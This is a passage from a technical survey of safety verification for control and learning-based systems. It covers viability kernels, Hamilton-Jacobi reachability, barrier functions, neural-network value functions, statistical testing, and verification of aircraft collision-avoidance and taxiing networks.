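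The extra caution barely slowed the cars in simulation, with an average lap of 8.41 seconds instead of 8.39. The car was still outside the track limits in 6 of 10,000 time steps, compared with 3 for the ordinary kernel. Liniger and Lygeros regard both counts as negligible. They had computed the kernels for a simplified car with four state variables, while the simulated car had six. An inner approximation protects against errors in solving the model, but not against errors in the model itself.

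### The cost of extra variables

A grid with 100 points per axis has 10⁴ cells for two state variables, 10⁸ for four and 10¹² for six. Liniger and Lygeros's finer grid had 157 million points, and the 12 hours were for the less computationally demanding of the two kernels. At the same rate, 10¹² points would take almost nine years. A computer 100 times as fast could handle only one more variable in the same time.

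Splitting only the undecided cells helps, but memory can still run out as the number of variables grows. The method that reasons about whole cells settled 88% to 98% of the volume for systems with two to four variables, but with a five-variable vehicle model it had settled only 11.5% when it ran out of memory on a laptop with 18 gigabytes.

Lagrangian methods avoid the grid by working with whole shapes. Kaynama and colleagues showed that one can compute the viability kernel through a series of short reachability problems. For a system that moves in discrete steps:

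Kⁿ⁺¹ = K ∩ Reach(Kⁿ)

Reach(Kⁿ) contains every state from which some action leads into Kⁿ in one step. The formula gives the same sets as Saint-Pierre's algorithm, but a program can apply it to a geometric shape by running the dynamics backwards and keeping the part of the result inside K. Researchers already had fast ways to run the dynamics backwards for linear systems with dozens of variables.

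The efficient versions assume linear dynamics and a convex constraint set, meaning a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The car braking before a wall meets both conditions. A vehicle that must steer around an obstacle does not meet the convexity condition, because some straight lines between permitted positions pass through the obstacle.

Choosing the shape involves a trade-off between accuracy and speed. Maidens, Kaynama and colleagues (2013), in *Lagrangian methods for approximating the viability kernel in high-dimensional systems*, compared three options:

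- Polytopes, which have flat sides, give the exact kernel in discrete time. Their corners multiply with each step, and the method becomes infeasible above four variables.
- Ellipsoids take a fixed amount of memory. The overlap of two ellipsoids is not itself an ellipsoid, so the program replaces it with the largest one that fits inside, and the losses build up over long horizons.
- Support vectors are points on the kernel's boundary, one for each direction the user chooses. The shape that they span lies inside the kernel, and more directions make it more accurate.

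All three err on the safe side when the system moves in discrete steps. In continuous time, a system could leave K and return between two steps. Kaynama and colleagues rule this out by first shrinking K by the greatest distance the state can travel in one step. Shorter steps require less shrinking. In a test with two variables, increasing the number of steps from 13 to 377 cut the error from 8.7% to 2.4% of the grid points used for comparison.

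Computing the safe set with ellipsoids can be much faster than using a grid. For a four-variable model of a Boeing 747 in cruise, the ellipsoid method took about 10 minutes, while a standard grid solver with 45 points per axis took 5.4 hours. The ellipsoid method took 986 seconds for a seven-variable model of a patient under anaesthesia, which no grid method could have handled directly.

Maidens and colleagues used a six-variable model of the anaesthetic propofol in an 11-year-old child. They computed the starting states from which the drug's concentrations could be kept within limits during a 90-minute operation, with a cap on the infusion rate. The kernel excluded states with little of the drug in the tissues that absorb it slowly, so from those states no way of running the pump under the cap could keep the concentrations within the limits. Maidens and colleagues conclude that it is important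 to give a large initial dose before the cap applies.

### From the value function to a safety filter

The value function also gives a safe action for every state. In the recursion, this is the action that leads to the highest V at the next state under the worst disturbance. In continuous time, it is the action that maximizes min_w ∇V · f.

The safe action is necessary only when the system is about to leave the safe set. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) therefore lets another controller act freely inside the set and imposes the safe action at the boundary. The paper describes this filter as least restrictive. The other controller can even be a program that is still learning.

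When time moves in steps, the filter has to check the next state as well as the current one. On the hand-worked grid, a car at (11, 4) may coast because its next state, (7, 4), is safe. A car at (10, 4) is also safe, with a value of 4, but coasting would take it to (6, 4), from which a crash is certain, so the filter has to brake immediately.

Fisac and colleagues tested their filter on a small quadrotor drone that was learning to fly up and down close to the ground. It learned a suitable controller without crashing, although the safety analysis treated the drone as a point mass. They then turned on a fan, whose airflow the analysis had not included. Such a disturbance can make the drone crash even when it follows the computed safe actions, so they added a check that compares the drone's observed motion with the disturbances assumed in the analysis. When the motion did not fit those assumptions,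 the drone kept away from the region where the model had become unreliable.

### Control barrier functions

A designer who needs only some safe set, and not the largest, can avoid solving for V. A *control barrier function* is a function h(x) such that every state with h ≥ 0 lies within the constraints, and in each of those states some action satisfies:

∇h · f(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)

The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant. At the edge of the set h is zero, so the condition requires that some action stop h from falling, which is Nagumo's condition again. Further inside, h may fall, but only at a limited rate. A system that starts with h ≥ 0 and always uses an action that meets the condition stays in the set. If there are disturbances, the action must meet the condition for all of them.

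For the car on the dry road, h = d − v²/8 is a barrier function. It certifies only the smaller safe set of the half-strength controller.

A filter based on h also intervenes earlier and more gently than the least restrictive filter. When the car is 50 m from the wall and moving at 16 m/s, h is 18 m. With α = 0.5 per second, h may fall at no more than 9 m/s, but coasting would make it fall at 16 m/s, so the car has to brake at 1.75 m/s² or more. The least restrictive filter would let the car coast until it was 16 m from the wall, then make it brake at the full 8 m/s².

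Checking a barrier function takes little computation because it requires only an inequality, with no recursion over the whole state space. Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin (2016), in *Computing an Inner and an Outer Approximation of the Viability Kernel*, used a closely related test for a car on a hilly road with a cliff at each end. The car had a weak motor and had to keep its speed within limits. They linearized the dynamics near the tops and bottoms of the hills, where the car can stand still, and derived a candidate function for each place. The test confirmed several elliptical safe sets, and the computation took 10 seconds.

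These ellipses covered only part of the kernel. To cover more of it, Monnet and colleagues divided the remaining states into boxes and looked for boxes from which the car could reach an ellipse without breaking its constraints. They also marked the boxes from which the car was certain to break its constraints. They accounted for every rounding error, so both results are guaranteed, but this stage took 1 hour and 23 minutes for a system with only two variables.

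Nobody has a general method for finding a barrier function that certifies a large set. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) derives one from the Hamilton-Jacobi value function V, whose safe set is the largest possible under the assumed disturbances. This avoids leaving out safe states, but it again requires computing V, which is hard when the system has many variables.

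## Safe sets for neural networks and systems with many variables

Three cars on an open plane have nine state variables, because each car has two coordinates and a heading. A grid with 100 points per axis would need 10¹⁸ cells. Researchers often replace such a grid with a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a program tunes until the output fits some criterion. The network takes a state and returns an estimate of V, the smallest future margin. It needs far less memory than the grid, but nothing ensures that it won't overestimate V, which could make an unsafe state look safe. Developers can test the resulting safe set to obtain a statistical guarantee. If the network is a small controller, they can sometimes prove that it is safe.

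### Learning the value function from its equation

Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, trained a network directly on the Hamilton-Jacobi variational inequality. Their network V_θ takes a state and a time, with θ standing for its weights. At randomly drawn states and times, the program measures how far the network is from satisfying the inequality:

loss = |V_θ(x, T) − l(x)| + λ |min{ l(x) − V_θ(x, t), ∂V_θ/∂t + maxᵤ min_w ∇V_θ · f(x, u, w) }|

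The first term applies only at the end of the horizon, T, where the true value equals the present margin, l. Without this term, the network could learn a low constant, which satisfies the inequality but gives no information about safety. The number λ balances the two terms. Training starts at T and gradually moves to earlier times.

The loss contains the slopes of V_θ, so the network must approximate both the slopes and the values accurately. Common networks consist of flat pieces, within which the slope cannot change. Bansal and Tomlin used sine functions instead, which cut the mean squared error roughly tenfold in a test with a known answer, where one vehicle chases another and the state has three variables. The learned tube put 0.43% of the volume on the wrong side of the boundary.

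Training took 16 hours for this test and 20 hours for a problem with nine variables, in which one vehicle chases two others. Earlier analyses had considered the vehicles two at a time, which omitted variables to make the computation easier but made the safe set too large. Analyzing all three together showed additional unsafe starts, from which the pursuer can force the two fleeing vehicles to collide with each other.

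A learned safe set can include unsafe starts even when the network's average error is small, because safety depends on the sign of V, and V is close to zero near the edge of the set. On the dry road, a car 50 m from the wall and moving at 29 m/s has a true value of −2.6 m. If the network overestimates V by 3 m there, it classifies the start as safe, but the car hits the wall at 6.4 m/s even under full braking. Well inside the safe set, the same error would not change the sign of V.

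The loss can be small even when such errors exist. It averages over many states, so a narrow region with large errors barely affects it. It also measures violations of the equation, which can add up over time. A constant violation of 0.3 m/s along a ten-second path changes the value at the start by 3 m. *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) extends to DeepReach an analysis of when the largest error shrinks to zero, but a result about the limit does not bound the error of a particular trained network. Bansal and Tomlin say that prediction errors are inevitable and make theoretical guarantees difficult.

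### Learning the value function from experience

DeepReach needs a formula for the dynamics, but reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its estimates by trial and error, needs only a simulator or recorded runs. Reinforcement learning could in principle use the recursion for V directly, but that recursion can have many solutions. For example, a car standing still 5 m from the wall stays there whether it brakes or coasts, so the recursion becomes V = min(5, V), and every value up to 5 satisfies it. A grid solver avoids the wrong solutions by starting from V = l, whereas a network starts from random weights and could settle on any of them.

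Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this problem with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min( l(x), maxᵤ V(f(x, u)) )

For the stationary car, the only solution is now V = 5. In general, each pass multiplies the largest difference between any two estimates by at most γ, so all estimates converge to the same function. When there are disturbances, *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the worst one for each action.

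Discounting can make the value too high, because it mixes the present margin with the worst future one. On the hand-worked grid, a crash is certain from (3, 3), where the true value is 0. The discounted value there is 0.39 with γ = 0.9 and 0.04 with γ = 0.99, so a filter that admits any start with a positive value would admit this one. The error vanishes as γ approaches 1, which is why programs often raise γ during training. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticizes discounted formulations that change the meaning of the reachable set, and proposes one that preserves the set's boundary.

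The training loss is the squared difference between the network's value for a state and the right-hand side of the recursion. The right-hand side includes the network's own estimate for the next state, so an error in that estimate becomes part of the training target for the current state. Information about a crash also moves back only one step per update. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks ahead a random number of steps and uses the worst margin the system actually had along the way.

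Chen and colleagues applied this method to a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom, to predict whether it would lose its balance or collide with something under a given walking policy. The method located the edge of the safe set more accurately than one-step training did. They assume that a robot in a safe state at the end of a finite run will remain safe, and they acknowledge that this assumption can bias their labels.

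### Testing a learned set

As with a computed value function, a developer can make a learned set more cautious by raising the threshold from zero to some positive δ. If no unsafe start has a learned value above 3 m, any δ above 3 m leaves only safe starts. A developer can't simulate every start to find the right δ, but can draw starts at random from a candidate set, run the system from each one and count the failures.

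Suppose that a share p of the starts in the set leads to failure. The probability that N independently drawn starts are all safe is then (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is greater than ε, this probability is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. To keep the risk of accepting such a bad set to at most β, the developer needs enough runs that:

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β

Taking logarithms gives:

N ≥ ln(1/β) / (−ln(1 − ε))

For ε = 0.001 and β = 0.01, the right-hand side is 4.6052/0.0010005, or about 4,602.9. A test of 4,603 independent runs without a failure therefore supports, with 99% confidence, the claim that at most 0.1% of starts fail. The number of state variables does not appear in the formula, so the test needs no more runs for nine variables than for two.

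Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.99% only doubles the number of runs, to 9,206. But claiming a lower failure rate takes many more runs, with 46,050 needed to claim a rate of at most 0.01% at 99% confidence.

The guarantee holds only for the distribution from which the developer drew the starts. If failing starts are 50 times as common in real use as in the tests, a failure rate of 0.1% becomes 5%. An attacker who can choose the start needs only one that fails. Even if the distribution is right, a 0.1% failure rate over a million starts means about 1,000 failures. The guarantee also requires the developer to choose the set and the controller before drawing the starts. If the developer repairs the controller after a failure, rerunning the same 4,603 starts would not give the same guarantee, because the repair may work only for those starts.

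Some failures in the test are acceptable if the developer accounts for them. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, use scenario optimization, a way of making decisions from random samples, to obtain a condition for k failures in N runs:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ (N choose i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing at most k failures if a share ε of all starts fails. With k = 0, the condition reduces to the earlier one. One failure raises the number of runs needed for the 0.1% claim from 4,603 to about 6,600.

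Lin and Bansal applied the condition to a set that DeepReach had learned for three cars, with nine state variables. Of 3,684,118 simulated starts, 731 failed, so they could say with 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the set was safe. They also compared a set that had no failures in testing with one about 45% larger that had some. At a much higher confidence level, the guaranteed safe share was 99.999% for the smaller set and 99.974% for the larger one.

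Conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out data to put bounds on new predictions, leads to the same condition. Lin and Bansal prove that the version they use is a special case of scenario optimization, so neither method gives a developer a stronger guarantee than the other.

Simulated failures can also serve as training data. Lin and Bansal retrained the network to predict the margins that its own controller achieved in simulation, penalizing overestimates more than underestimates. For a rocket that had to land without entering no-go zones, the original network gave no usable safe set at their required safety level of 99.99%, while the retrained network gave a substantial one. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work. Sampling is poorly suited to these, because simulations with random gusts of wind support a claim only about random gusts and may never include the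 worst one.

### Proving that a neural-network controller is safe

A proof can rule out even very rare failures if its assumptions hold. Much of the work on such proofs concerns ACAS X, a family of systems that advise pilots on how to avoid other aircraft. Its designers compute the best advice in advance and store it in a table. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), the raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can compress the table, but its advice sometimes differs from the table's.

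Many verification tools check properties of a network's advice at a single moment. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes ten such properties for 45 collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons each, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. A property of this kind is that the network advises a strong right turn when another aircraft approaches from the left. Proving it does not establish that the two aircraft stay apart, because that also depends on how they move and what the network advises next.

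Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, included the motion. They built two simplified systems, one that advises pilots to climb or descend and one that advises them to turn. The proof has four steps:

1. Divide the possible encounters into cells, each covering a small range of positions, speeds or headings, and times.
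2. For each cell, use a verification tool to find every piece of advice that the network could give anywhere in it.
3. Compute where each piece of advice could lead one second later, and mark every cell that this region touches.
4. Repeat from the marked cells until one of them contains a near miss, or until the marked set stops changing.

A near miss means that the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. If the marked set stops changing and contains no near miss, the aircraft stay safe at all later times. The method treats any advice that is possible somewhere in a cell as possible everywhere in it, so it can overestimate the danger but not underestimate it. A failed proof therefore does not mean that the system is unsafe.

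| | Climb and descend | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 9 | 40 |
| Cells | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| Checks of a network on a cell | 52.5 million | 14.8 billion |
| Computing time for the checks | 5.54 CPU-hours | 227 CPU-hours |

Julian and Kochenderfer proved both systems safe, but only under narrow assumptions. The climb-and-descend proof assumes that the other aircraft flies level. It holds when the pilot's acceleration differs from the expected value by up to 5 ft/s², but fails at 6 ft/s². The turning proof assumes that the other aircraft flies straight and that the pilot turns at exactly the expected rate. Retraining the networks to give warnings more often allowed deviations of 0.2 degrees per second from that rate.

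If the pilot took three seconds to respond, the climb-and-descend system could keep reversing its advice until a near miss occurred. Adding a rule against repeated reversals made it possible to prove the system safe again. For the turning system, Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed, or when position measurements could be off by 5% of the distance. Some of these limits arise because the proof must cover every possible motion. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) points out that a system counts as unsafe under this kind of analysis even if a near miss requires a very unlikely sequence of accelerations.

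The same method can identify safe starting positions. Julian and Kochenderfer proved that the turning system was safe if, at the start, the pilot could fly straight for 24 seconds without coming within 2,000 feet of the other aircraft. The proof failed when they reduced this time to 20 seconds.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, checked whether a network always follows a set of rules for safe advice that other researchers had already proved safe for unlimited time. This avoided tracking the aircraft from cell to cell. They used networks with 270 neurons, again assumed that the other aircraft flies level, and left out the advisory "clear of conflict".

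Each of the eight networks handled encounters that followed one particular piece of earlier advice. Two were safe. For each of the other six, the tool took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours to list between 5,259 and 49,428 regions with unsafe advice. In one case, the network's advice changes from climb to descend, which leads to a near miss six seconds later. These results do not conflict with those of Julian and Kochenderfer, who proved different networks safe. Even the two safe networks failed in some encounters when the other aircraft was not flying level.

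More recent tools still handle few variables. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* describes a tool that calculates sets of states forward from the starting states and backward from the failure set, and proves safety if the two results do not overlap. This took four to seven minutes for 50 time steps of a car with four state variables, and about an hour for only ten steps of an aircraft with six. The tool can also calculate starting states from which the system is certain to reach a goal, but this calculation remains sensitive to the number of variables.

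Christensen and colleagues keep the network and correct its mistakes with a small table. They compare the network's advice with the original table at every grid point, and store the original's advice in the small table wherever the two differ. The networks in their best designs match the original at 97% or more of the points, and the small table covers the rest. For turning advice, the combination takes up almost a thousand times less space than the original. It reproduces the original exactly at the grid points but not necessarily between them. Any unsafe advice in the original table also remains, because the method only guarantees agreement with that table.

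### Safe sets learned from images

Robots that rely on cameras have a different problem, because images do not come with a list of state variables. One solution is a world model, a neural network that compresses images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how actions change it. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) adds a classifier that recognizes failures in the latent state, then learns a value function from the world model's predictions. The classifier can capture failures that are hard to express in equations, such as those involving liquids. In one experiment the latent state had 544 numbers, far too many to compute the value function exactly.

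A user may also want to change what counts as failure. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify failure with an image while the robot is operating. A latent state belongs to the failure set if it is similar enough to the image. The similarity threshold sets the size of the failure set, and therefore of the safe set.

The value function can be no more accurate than the predictions it relies on, which can be badly wrong in unfamiliar situations. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a world model predicting the outcome of actions that take the robot into a failure region. Once the situation no longer resembles the training data, the model predicts that the robot will suddenly jump to a safe place. The safety estimate is then too high, so the filter may fail to prevent even kinds of failure it has learned to recognize. The proposed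 filters therefore account for the model's uncertainty.

In *V-MORALS*, Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) make a grid usable again by compressing images into a latent space with few dimensions. They encode short sequences of images because a single image does not show how fast anything is moving. They divide the latent space into cells and use a learned model to predict where each cell's corners will go. They draw a ball around each prediction, large enough to cover other points from the same cell, and record every cell that the balls touch. Following these connections between cells shows which starts lead to success and which to failure, for example whether a simulated humanoid stands up.

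This method keeps only cells that contain training data, along with their neighbours, so its conclusions don't cover starting conditions far from the data. Within those cells, its conclusions depend on how well the learned model matches the robot. The balls allow for differences between points in a cell, but they do not by themselves bound the model's error. The number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of latent dimensions.

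A developer could apply the zero-failure test to any of these sets, since the formula does not depend on how the set was found. The runs would have to use the real robot, because runs inside a world model support only a claim about the world model. At ten minutes each, 4,603 physical runs would take one robot about 32 days without a break.

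## Deriving the environment conditions a system can tolerate

Reachability methods take the disturbances as given and compute the safe starts. An engineer can instead fix the system and its start, then work out the environments in which a safety claim holds. For a car 50 m from the wall and moving at 25 m/s, rearranging v² ≤ 2ad gives a ≥ v²/(2d), or 6.25 m/s². The car can stop in time if and only if its brakes can deliver at least that deceleration on the road it is on. Computer scientists have derived conditions of this kind since the 1970s, at first for ordinary programs.

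### Weakest preconditions

Edsger Dijkstra introduced the *weakest precondition* in 1975. It is the condition a program's starting state must meet for the program to finish with a desired property. It is called "weakest" because it allows every starting state that works, while any other sufficient condition allows only some of them.

Suppose a program spends $10 from an account, and the balance b must be at least 0 afterward. Substituting b − 10 for b in that goal gives b − 10 ≥ 0, so the weakest precondition is b ≥ 10. The balances that satisfy it form a backward reachable set, with the goal as the target and the program as a fixed controller. For a sequence of instructions, the calculation starts with the last one, and each result becomes the goal for the instruction before it.

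Even a short program can have an awkward precondition. Suppose that after spending the $10, the program also buys a $70 ticket if at least $50 remains. The account then stays out of debt if it starts with at least $10 but less than $60, or with at least $80. An account with $40 is safe, but one with $70 ends up overdrawn.

The same idea works for probabilities. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) derives the weakest condition on the distribution of starting states that keeps the probability of an error within a limit. In one of its examples, the system fails with probability 0.2 from one state and 0.1 from another. The error probability then stays within a limit of 0.15 exactly when the system starts in the riskier state at most half the time.

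### Assumptions that make a task possible

A system that runs indefinitely, such as a circuit or a server, needs a condition on what its environment does over time. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) derive such conditions before anyone has designed the system. They start from a specification that no system can meet, because the environment can always prevent it, and look for an assumption about the environment under which some system can meet it.

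In one example from hardware design, a circuit receives the signals "request" and "cancel" and can send the signal "grant". It must eventually grant every request, but it may not send a grant in the step after a cancel or another grant. If the environment sends "cancel" forever, no circuit can meet both requirements. Assuming that the environment never cancels would solve the problem, but it would also rule out harmless cancellations. It is enough to make the weaker assumption that after each request, there is a later step in which the environment does not cancel or the circuit sends a grant.

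Chatterjee and colleagues look for assumptions that meet three requirements:

- **Sufficiency.** Some system can meet the specification whenever the assumption holds.
- **Realizability for the environment.** The environment can make the assumption true whatever the system does. Otherwise the system could falsify the assumption and owe nothing. A promise that a shopping agent stays within budget "provided that it checks the prices" has this defect, because an agent that never checks prices cannot break it.
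- **Maximality.** No weaker assumption is also sufficient.

Several assumptions can be maximal at once. In the earlier train example, an agent must choose between two tickets before it learns which seller adds a fee. Assuming that seller A adds no fee is sufficient, because the agent can then buy from A, and the same is true for seller B. The weaker assumption that at least one of them adds no fee is not sufficient, because the agent doesn't know which one. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which a system must set its output before it knows which of two signals will arrive.

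A logically weaker assumption can also restrict the system instead of the environment. For example, a bell might be required to ring one second after each button press but never to ring in two consecutive seconds. The natural assumption is that nobody presses the button in two consecutive seconds. A weaker assumption also allows every history in which the bell has rung without a press. It is still sufficient, but only for a bell that never rings without a press, even though the original specification allowed the bell to do so.

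To avoid this, Chatterjee and colleagues find all the situations from which the system and the environment could still meet the specification by cooperating. They then forbid only the environment's moves out of those situations. For assumptions about what must never happen, this method efficiently computes the unique smallest set of forbidden moves. For assumptions about what must eventually happen, finding the smallest set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm handles large cases efficiently.

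### Safe environmental envelopes

*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) starts from a finished system C, a model E of its normal environment and a property P that C guarantees in E. E is a finite diagram of states and transitions, with each transition labelled by an action such as a key press. A *deviation* is a set of transitions added to E. Removing transitions needs no analysis, because it only takes away behaviours that C is already safe against. The *safety envelope*, Δ, is the set of the largest deviations under which P still holds.

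Their smallest example works equally well as a story about a shop and an agent that pays every invoice. The agent's account covers two invoices. The shop can be in the state "open", "billed" or "archived". Normally it sends one invoice, which moves it from open to billed, and then stops. The envelope contains three deviations:

1. The shop may also send invoices that move it from open to archived and from billed to archived.
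2. It may also send invoices that move it from open to archived and from archived to billed.
3. It may send any invoice from the archived state, provided that no invoice leads into that state.

Either of the first two deviations alone allows at most two invoices. Together they would let the shop alternate between billed and archived forever, and the agent would run out of money. No single largest deviation exists, so Δ has to be a list.

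The algorithm finds this list as follows:

1. Add every possible transition to E.
2. Combine the result with C and P, so that each combined state records the state of the environment, the state of the system and how close P is to failing.
3. Remove the failures. Then, working backwards, remove every combined state from which the environment's normal transitions can lead to failure.
4. Choose a group of the remaining states that includes the start and that normal transitions never leave. Delete every added transition that could leave the group. The added transitions that survive form a tolerated deviation.
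5. Repeat step 4 for every such group, and discard any deviation that lies inside a larger one.

Step 3 computes an invariance kernel because the normal environment can take any of its transitions. Testing every deviation directly would be infeasible even for a small model. An environment with five states and nine actions has 225 possible transitions, which can be combined into about 5 × 10⁶⁷ different sets. The number of groups in step 4 can also grow exponentially, but a shortcut skips groups whose states are not connected.

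Meira-Góes and colleagues applied the method to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose overdoses killed several patients. In the normal environment, a nurse types "x" for X-rays or "e" for electrons, presses Enter, waits for the message "beam ready" and presses "b" to fire. P requires a part called the flattener to be in place whenever the machine fires X-rays. Ordinary verification finds no fault in the Therac-25 or its predecessor, the Therac-20, because both are safe if the nurse follows this routine.

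The Therac-20 and Therac-25 have different envelopes. Suppose the nurse types "e" by mistake, presses the up arrow and types "x" instead. The Therac-20 tolerates this correction because its hardware blocks the beam until the flattener has moved into place. The Therac-25 lacks that hardware, so a nurse who works quickly can fire an unflattened X-ray beam. The Therac-25's largest tolerated deviation contained 21 transitions, compared with 26 for the Therac-20. Meira-Góes and colleagues then changed the software in the model to ignore keyboard input after the "beam ready" message until the flattener was in place. This made the Therac-25 exactly as tolerant as the Therac-20.

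| System | States in its model | A deviation it does not tolerate | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | 21 | The nurse switches from electrons to X-rays | 4.9 s |
| Voting machine | 13 | The voter leaves before confirming the vote | 0.5 s |
| Ticket gates for London's Oyster card | 17 | Any of those considered | 0.5 s |
| Patient-controlled pain-relief pump | 105 | Someone unplugs the pump during treatment | 1.9 s |

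Without the shortcut, the algorithm exceeded a five-minute limit on all four systems. The Therac result is also easier to obtain in hindsight, because the model's builders worked from a published investigation of the accidents, and the model already contained the up arrow and a flattener that takes time to move.

For machines that move, a distance can describe a deviation better than a list of transitions. *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (2026) computes how large a disturbance a controller tolerates in each state and for each action. On the hand-worked braking grid, coasting from distance 11 at speed 4 leads to distance 7, the smallest safe distance for that speed, so landing even one unit closer to the wall would be unsafe. Braking leads to distance 8 at speed 3, where the car needs only 4, so it could land up to four units closer and still be safe.

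### Assumptions on a perception network

Cameras make the environment much harder to model, because nobody can list every effect of glare, rain or dirt on a neural network that interprets images. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) therefore leaves the camera and the network out of the model. It derives the weakest assumption on the network's outputs that keeps the rest of the system safe.

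The case study uses TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line from a photograph. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. The simplest model divides distance and heading into three ranges each, which gives nine possible estimates.

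Păsăreanu and colleagues first check that the aircraft stays safe if every estimate is correct. They then let the network produce any estimate at any time, and work backwards from failure to find the estimates that make it unavoidable. Forbidding those estimates gives the weakest assumption under which the aircraft stays safe.

Many wrong estimates are harmless. The controller steers straight ahead if the aircraft seems to be on the line and parallel to it, left of the line and heading right, or right of the line and heading left. Confusing these three situations doesn't change the steering. But when the aircraft is right of the line and heading further right, only the three estimates that make the controller turn left are safe. A developer can test the network against these requirements, which are looser than requiring a correct estimate every time.

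The assumption can also serve as a monitor during operation, but the software has only TaxiNet's estimates of the aircraft's position. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore derive a version that refers only to those estimates. This version can be stricter than the original, and for some systems it would forbid every sequence of estimates. For the simplest taxiing model, the derived assumption has seven states, while the model of the controller and the aircraft has 99. With 101 distance ranges instead of three, the assumption has 301 states and takes 82 seconds to compute, while the model has 92,709 states.

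In the model, the monitor guarantees safety by aborting the run at the first forbidden estimate. The guarantee holds however wrong the network is, so it covers fog, glare and even attacks on the camera. It does not cover an icy taxiway, which changes how the aircraft responds to steering. The drawback is that the probability of an abort tends towards 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network. For the guarantee to hold on a real aircraft, the intervention would also have to take effect in time.

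An airport can check the lighting in advance more easily than it can check a condition on a network's outputs. Watson and colleagues found that TaxiNet estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They built a separate probabilistic model for each lighting condition and calculated the risk of the aircraft straying too far from the centerline within 40 steps. The aircraft started on the centerline and parallel to it with a probability of at least 90%.

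| Lighting | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Model built from all images together | 30.7% |

The combined model overestimates the risk in bright light tenfold and underestimates it in the dark. The separate models support a condition that an operator can follow, such as using the system only in bright light. However, an expert has to list the relevant conditions and supply representative images for each. If fog is not on the list, the analysis does not cover it.

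### How far learned controllers tolerate change

When the network chooses the actions, the derivation has no conventional controller to start from. In *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) define a controller's tolerance as the largest set of environment parameters, such as friction or steering strength, under which it always meets its specification. They consider this set intractable to compute for a neural network they can only run and observe, so they search instead for the smallest change to these parameters that causes a failure.

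Such a search gives an upper limit on the tolerance, and the true tolerance may be lower. For an adaptive cruise control system, one version of the search found no failure closer than a normalized distance of 0.138 from the usual parameters, but another version found one at 0.110. An engineer who had run only the first version might have believed that the system tolerated every change up to 0.138.

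*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) finds noise levels a controller can tolerate by running it 10,000 times at each point on a grid of levels. It accepts a level only if the failure rate is at most 5%, with 90% confidence for the whole grid. A nine-point grid gives nine chances for a lucky sample to make an unsafe level look safe, so each point needs about 98.9% confidence. A run counts as a failure if the controller breaks a safety limit or doesn't complete its task, so a robot can't pass by stopping immediately.

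Without noise, only two of the twelve controllers passed. A third failed in 4.6% of its runs, but GS and colleagues rejected it because the upper bound on its true failure rate was 5.1%. One of the two that passed steers a simulated robot to a goal. It tolerated the highest level of noise in its actions, failing 3.0% of the time, but failed 68% of the time when the same level of noise also affected its observations. GS and colleagues call the accepted region an operational design domain, although they tested only the noise levels on the grid, not those in between.

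The conditions a controller can tolerate often depend on its training. *RL-STPA* (2026), a hazard analysis of a learned agent, concludes that the agent is safe only in conditions close to those of its training, with obstacles of a fixed size and wind up to 4.5 m/s. It proposes further training in stronger wind as the remedy.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, enlarge the set of starting states during training. They begin with a small, mathematically certified set, then repeatedly train the controller, test it on random starts and disturbances, and enlarge the set. The final set had 6.14 times the volume of the certified one for a cart balancing a pole, and 224 times for a quadrotor.

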